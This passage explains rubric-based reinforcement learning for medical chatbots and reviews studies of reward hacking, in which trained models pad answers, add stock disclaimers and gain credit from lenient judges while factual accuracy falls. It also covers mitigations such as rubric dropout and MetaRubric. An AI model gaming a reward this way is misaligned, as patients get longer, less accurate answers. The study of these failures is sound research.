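These experiments usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a program adjusts the model to make answers that receive a high *reward* more likely. With a rubric, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a model judge marks as met. The formula is the same as for a Weval score, except that each rating is 1 (met) or 0 (not met). If a criterion describes a fault, an answer gets that criterion's weight by avoiding the fault.

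Suppose a patient asks, "I forgot my blood pressure tablet yesterday. Should I take two today?" The model writes two answers. The short one says no, and tells the patient to take one as usual and call the doctor if they feel faint or have chest pain. The other is 600 words long, covers everything in the rubric, and adds that grapefruit juice is safe with any blood pressure tablet, which is false.

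| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to take a double dose | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names at least three warning symptoms | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests a way to remember tablets | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions a doctor or pharmacist | 1 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1 |

The program compares each reward with the average for that question, here 0.75. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the padded one become slightly more likely and answers like the short one slightly less likely. In the experiments below, the model typically writes 8 or 16 answers to each question, and the program repeats this process hundreds of times.

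The judge made no mistakes in this example. The false claim didn't lower the reward because the rubric has no criterion about accuracy, so a better judge would have given the same rewards. A worse judge might credit the short answer with three symptoms when it names only two, and adding criteria wouldn't fix that.

If patients repair the rubric by adding "contains no false medical claims" with a weight of 4, both answers score 8/12, and the model learns nothing from a tie. The weight has to be higher than 4, and the judge has to know about grapefruit. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points can also hide important differences. Under the original rubric, an answer that lists symptoms and gives a tip for remembering tablets, but never says whether to take two, gets the same 0.5 as the short answer.

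### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* ("reward hacking" is the usual name for gaming by a model in training). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own machine-written rubric from the RubricHub collection.

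In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but never supplied the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of criteria in both fields.

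Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training, the weak judge was mostly rewarding new "successes" that the panel couldn't find in the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues saw much the same pattern in medicine when they trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These are still small compared with current commercial models, which might write better answers but might also find a judge's weaknesses faster.

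The judges made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted something that was only on the same topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. A community can avoid some mistakes of the first kind by limiting each criterion to one requirement.

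The panel is an imperfect standard. On a different set of answers, medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field, and panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with those experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two judges being checked, scored 80, so the panel was no closer to the experts than it was. The weak judge scored about 75, so the panel's verdict on that judge is more believable.

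### When the rubric leaves things out

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medicine with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

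| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults such as false statements. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model met far more of the criteria for including a safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

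*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of the method, had already recommended criteria for common or risky errors. But a list of faults is much harder to complete than a list of facts, because an answer can be misleading in countless ways.

The comparison "without the rubric" also used criteria. The panel had instructions to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to put a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. These instructions amount to a small general rubric that counts heavily against long answers. Over the course of training, answers that met more of the rubric's content criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. Some patients might prefer the fuller answers, though they would have trouble telling which claims were false.

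A stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 1 point with the stronger judge and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 with the stronger judge and 1.7 with the weak one. The panel still preferred the original model in all four runs, so better judging didn't make up for what the rubrics lacked.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding faults. Among questions with a clear winner, judgements with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% in the earlier comparison. The extra penalties may help explain this. Without the rubric, the panel still preferred the original model, by 407 questions to 311, but the overall rating fell by only 0.24, less than before. The penalties can't explain the smaller fall, because the model never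 trained on these rubrics.

Meanwhile, the model's score on HealthBench, a physician-written test, rose from 0.214 to 0.316. A developer who looked only at that score would have thought the training had clearly succeeded.

### Ignoring some criteria at random

A model can learn to satisfy a criterion by putting the same stock phrase in every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make this less rewarding by ignoring a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards were still comparable.

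To see whether this worked, they had two judges grade answers to questions outside the training set every 20 training steps. One was the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The idea comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found in 2023 that scores from learned reward models can keep rising after true quality has peaked.

The same thing happened when Qwen3-8B was trained on medical rubrics without dropout. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. The next table compares this result with training at 50% dropout. Its last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

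| Training | Stronger judge's best score | Stronger judge's late score | Late gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout closed about a fifth of the gap in science but only a twentieth in medicine. The medical result could be due to chance, since two runs of the same dropout setting on a smaller model ended three points apart. In the smallest model, the gap in medicine widened slightly. Ignoring 60% of the criteria at each step made the 8B medical model's score late in training worse than using them all, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

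Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a stock phrase still earns credit if one copy of a criterion remains after the others are dropped. Dropping similar criteria together raised the score the stronger judge gave late in training by another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine. A patient group would have the same problem if its rubric asked for courtesy in five slightly different ways.

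Stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the model trained without dropout scored ten points higher at its peak than the dropout model did late in training. But a developer who sees only the training judge's scores can't tell when that peak occurs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

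Dropout also can't protect anything the rubric never included. The earlier example, where a community scores one of four attributes at random, has the same limit.

### Checking that the content is there

Judges sometimes give credit for content that is missing. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

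Fan and Yoon tested how common this is on 1,000 answers from training that a judge had credited. GPT-5.5 deleted all the parts of each answer that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the content, but probably not in most of the answers. A clinic could easily copy this test by deleting the apology from 50 answers and counting how often the judge still finds one.

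They also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria with each of these judges. The reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models declined, so even expert-written criteria could be gamed when the judge applied them poorly.

For each criterion, MetaRubric has the judge separately score whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. In most of the experiments, a small second model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the chatbot's answer, which is hard if the facts are missing. Between stages of training, the system rewords vague criteria and gives more weight to the types of criteria that the chatbot fails most often.

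On the hardest HealthBench questions, Qwen3-8B scored 4.2 out of 100 for accuracy before training, 7.2 after ordinary rubric training and 10.3 with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the ordinary training method, reached 9.7 without MetaRubric's checks, so MetaRubric's advantage is modest. Fan and Yoon measured the mismatch between the training judge and the panel only under ordinary training, so their results don't show how far MetaRubric narrowed it.

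### Evidence of real improvement

Rubric training makes models better at some things. The best evidence comes from PubMedQA, a test in which a model reads the summary of a medical study and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. In Fan and Yoon's experiments, ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 44.2% to 70.0%. Because the test has fixed answers, a model can't raise its score by flattering a judge. But one criterion in each training rubric contained the correct answer, and a community writing a rubric for respect would have no correct answer to include.

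Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary training with training in which they deliberately added a flaw to the scoring. Ordinary training of Qwen3-4B on HealthBench raised its score on that test from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score instead fell to 36.1. Bonuses for particular words or for kind wishes did less harm, and the model still finished slightly above its starting score. The criteria were the same each time, so how much a rubric improves a model depends a great deal on the judge's quirks.

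*Autorubric* describes a model trained on expert-curated criteria. Its average score on other questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but style and formatting improved most, and some factual criteria remained unmet. These gains would not suit patients who care more about a correct diagnosis than about formal address.

Nearly all of these studies use another AI model to measure "true" quality, and that model may miss the same flaws as the judge used in training. A few studies add other checks. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which studies a medical model trained with rubrics, compares its judges' scores with a doctor's and re-scores the same answers with other judges. These checks make it less likely that the model learned only what one judge rewards. *Rubricon* (2026) trains on machine-written rubrics and tests on physicians' criteria for questions the model hasn't seen. A community could ask for the same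 arrangement, with its own rubric used for testing instead of training.

### What community authorship changes

Human authors seem to notice things that models miss. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares machine-written medical rubrics with human ones and finds that models capture some of the general intent but not the detailed criteria that come from clinical experience. If those details matter to patients, including them should reduce the harm from an incomplete list. Communities may also be good at naming faults, because people remember being scolded or ignored. The machine-written rubrics had too few criteria that name faults, such as "No blame for coming late."

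But the criteria need enough weight to affect what the model learns. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each. If patients added three of average weight, those three would make up about 9% of the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the criteria about avoiding faults had about that much weight, and the model got no better at meeting them. Patients who hear that a developer has included their criteria should therefore ask what share of the reward depends on them.

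A human-written rubric can also have gaps. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that compares new answers during training and adds criteria for differences the existing rubric misses. It beat training on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8 percentage points on general tests.

In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric. For example, if a rubric asks only for the capital of France, an answer can get full marks even if it says that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia. After up to seven rounds of revision, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Small models trained on the revised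 rubrics also did better in comparisons that corrected for length, which suggests that they hadn't just learned to write longer answers.

These methods automate the choice of new criteria. MetaRubric reworded 45% of the HealthBench criteria it trained on, and it also automated the check that the reworded criteria kept their meaning. A community could instead use a model to find gaps in its criteria and decide for itself how to fill them. For example, staff could prompt a model to write the worst answer that would still get full marks, and patients could say what was wrong with it and write the missing criterion.

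Communities could also supply examples instead of criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) starts from expert human writing and has a model work out criteria that distinguish it from AI writing. The clinic could likewise provide its best nurses' replies to patients. But the model would then write the rubric, and its criteria might favour its own style.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a community-written rubric and then asked the community whether the answers had improved. The closest is Collective Constitutional AI, in which Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles gathered from the American public and another on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe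 the matter positively, while the other model might refuse to answer.

This suggests that training on the public's wishes needn't make a model less capable. But the public had written general principles, not a weighted rubric. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed these principles, so they couldn't have distinguished a model that had adopted them from one that had learned to sound as if it had.

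The clinic could run a more direct test if the developer saved a copy of the chatbot from before training. Patients would see both versions' answers to new questions, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they would rather receive. A nurse would check both answers for errors that patients might miss. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to detect a preference as strong as the panel's 78% for the original model, but too large to detect a slight one.
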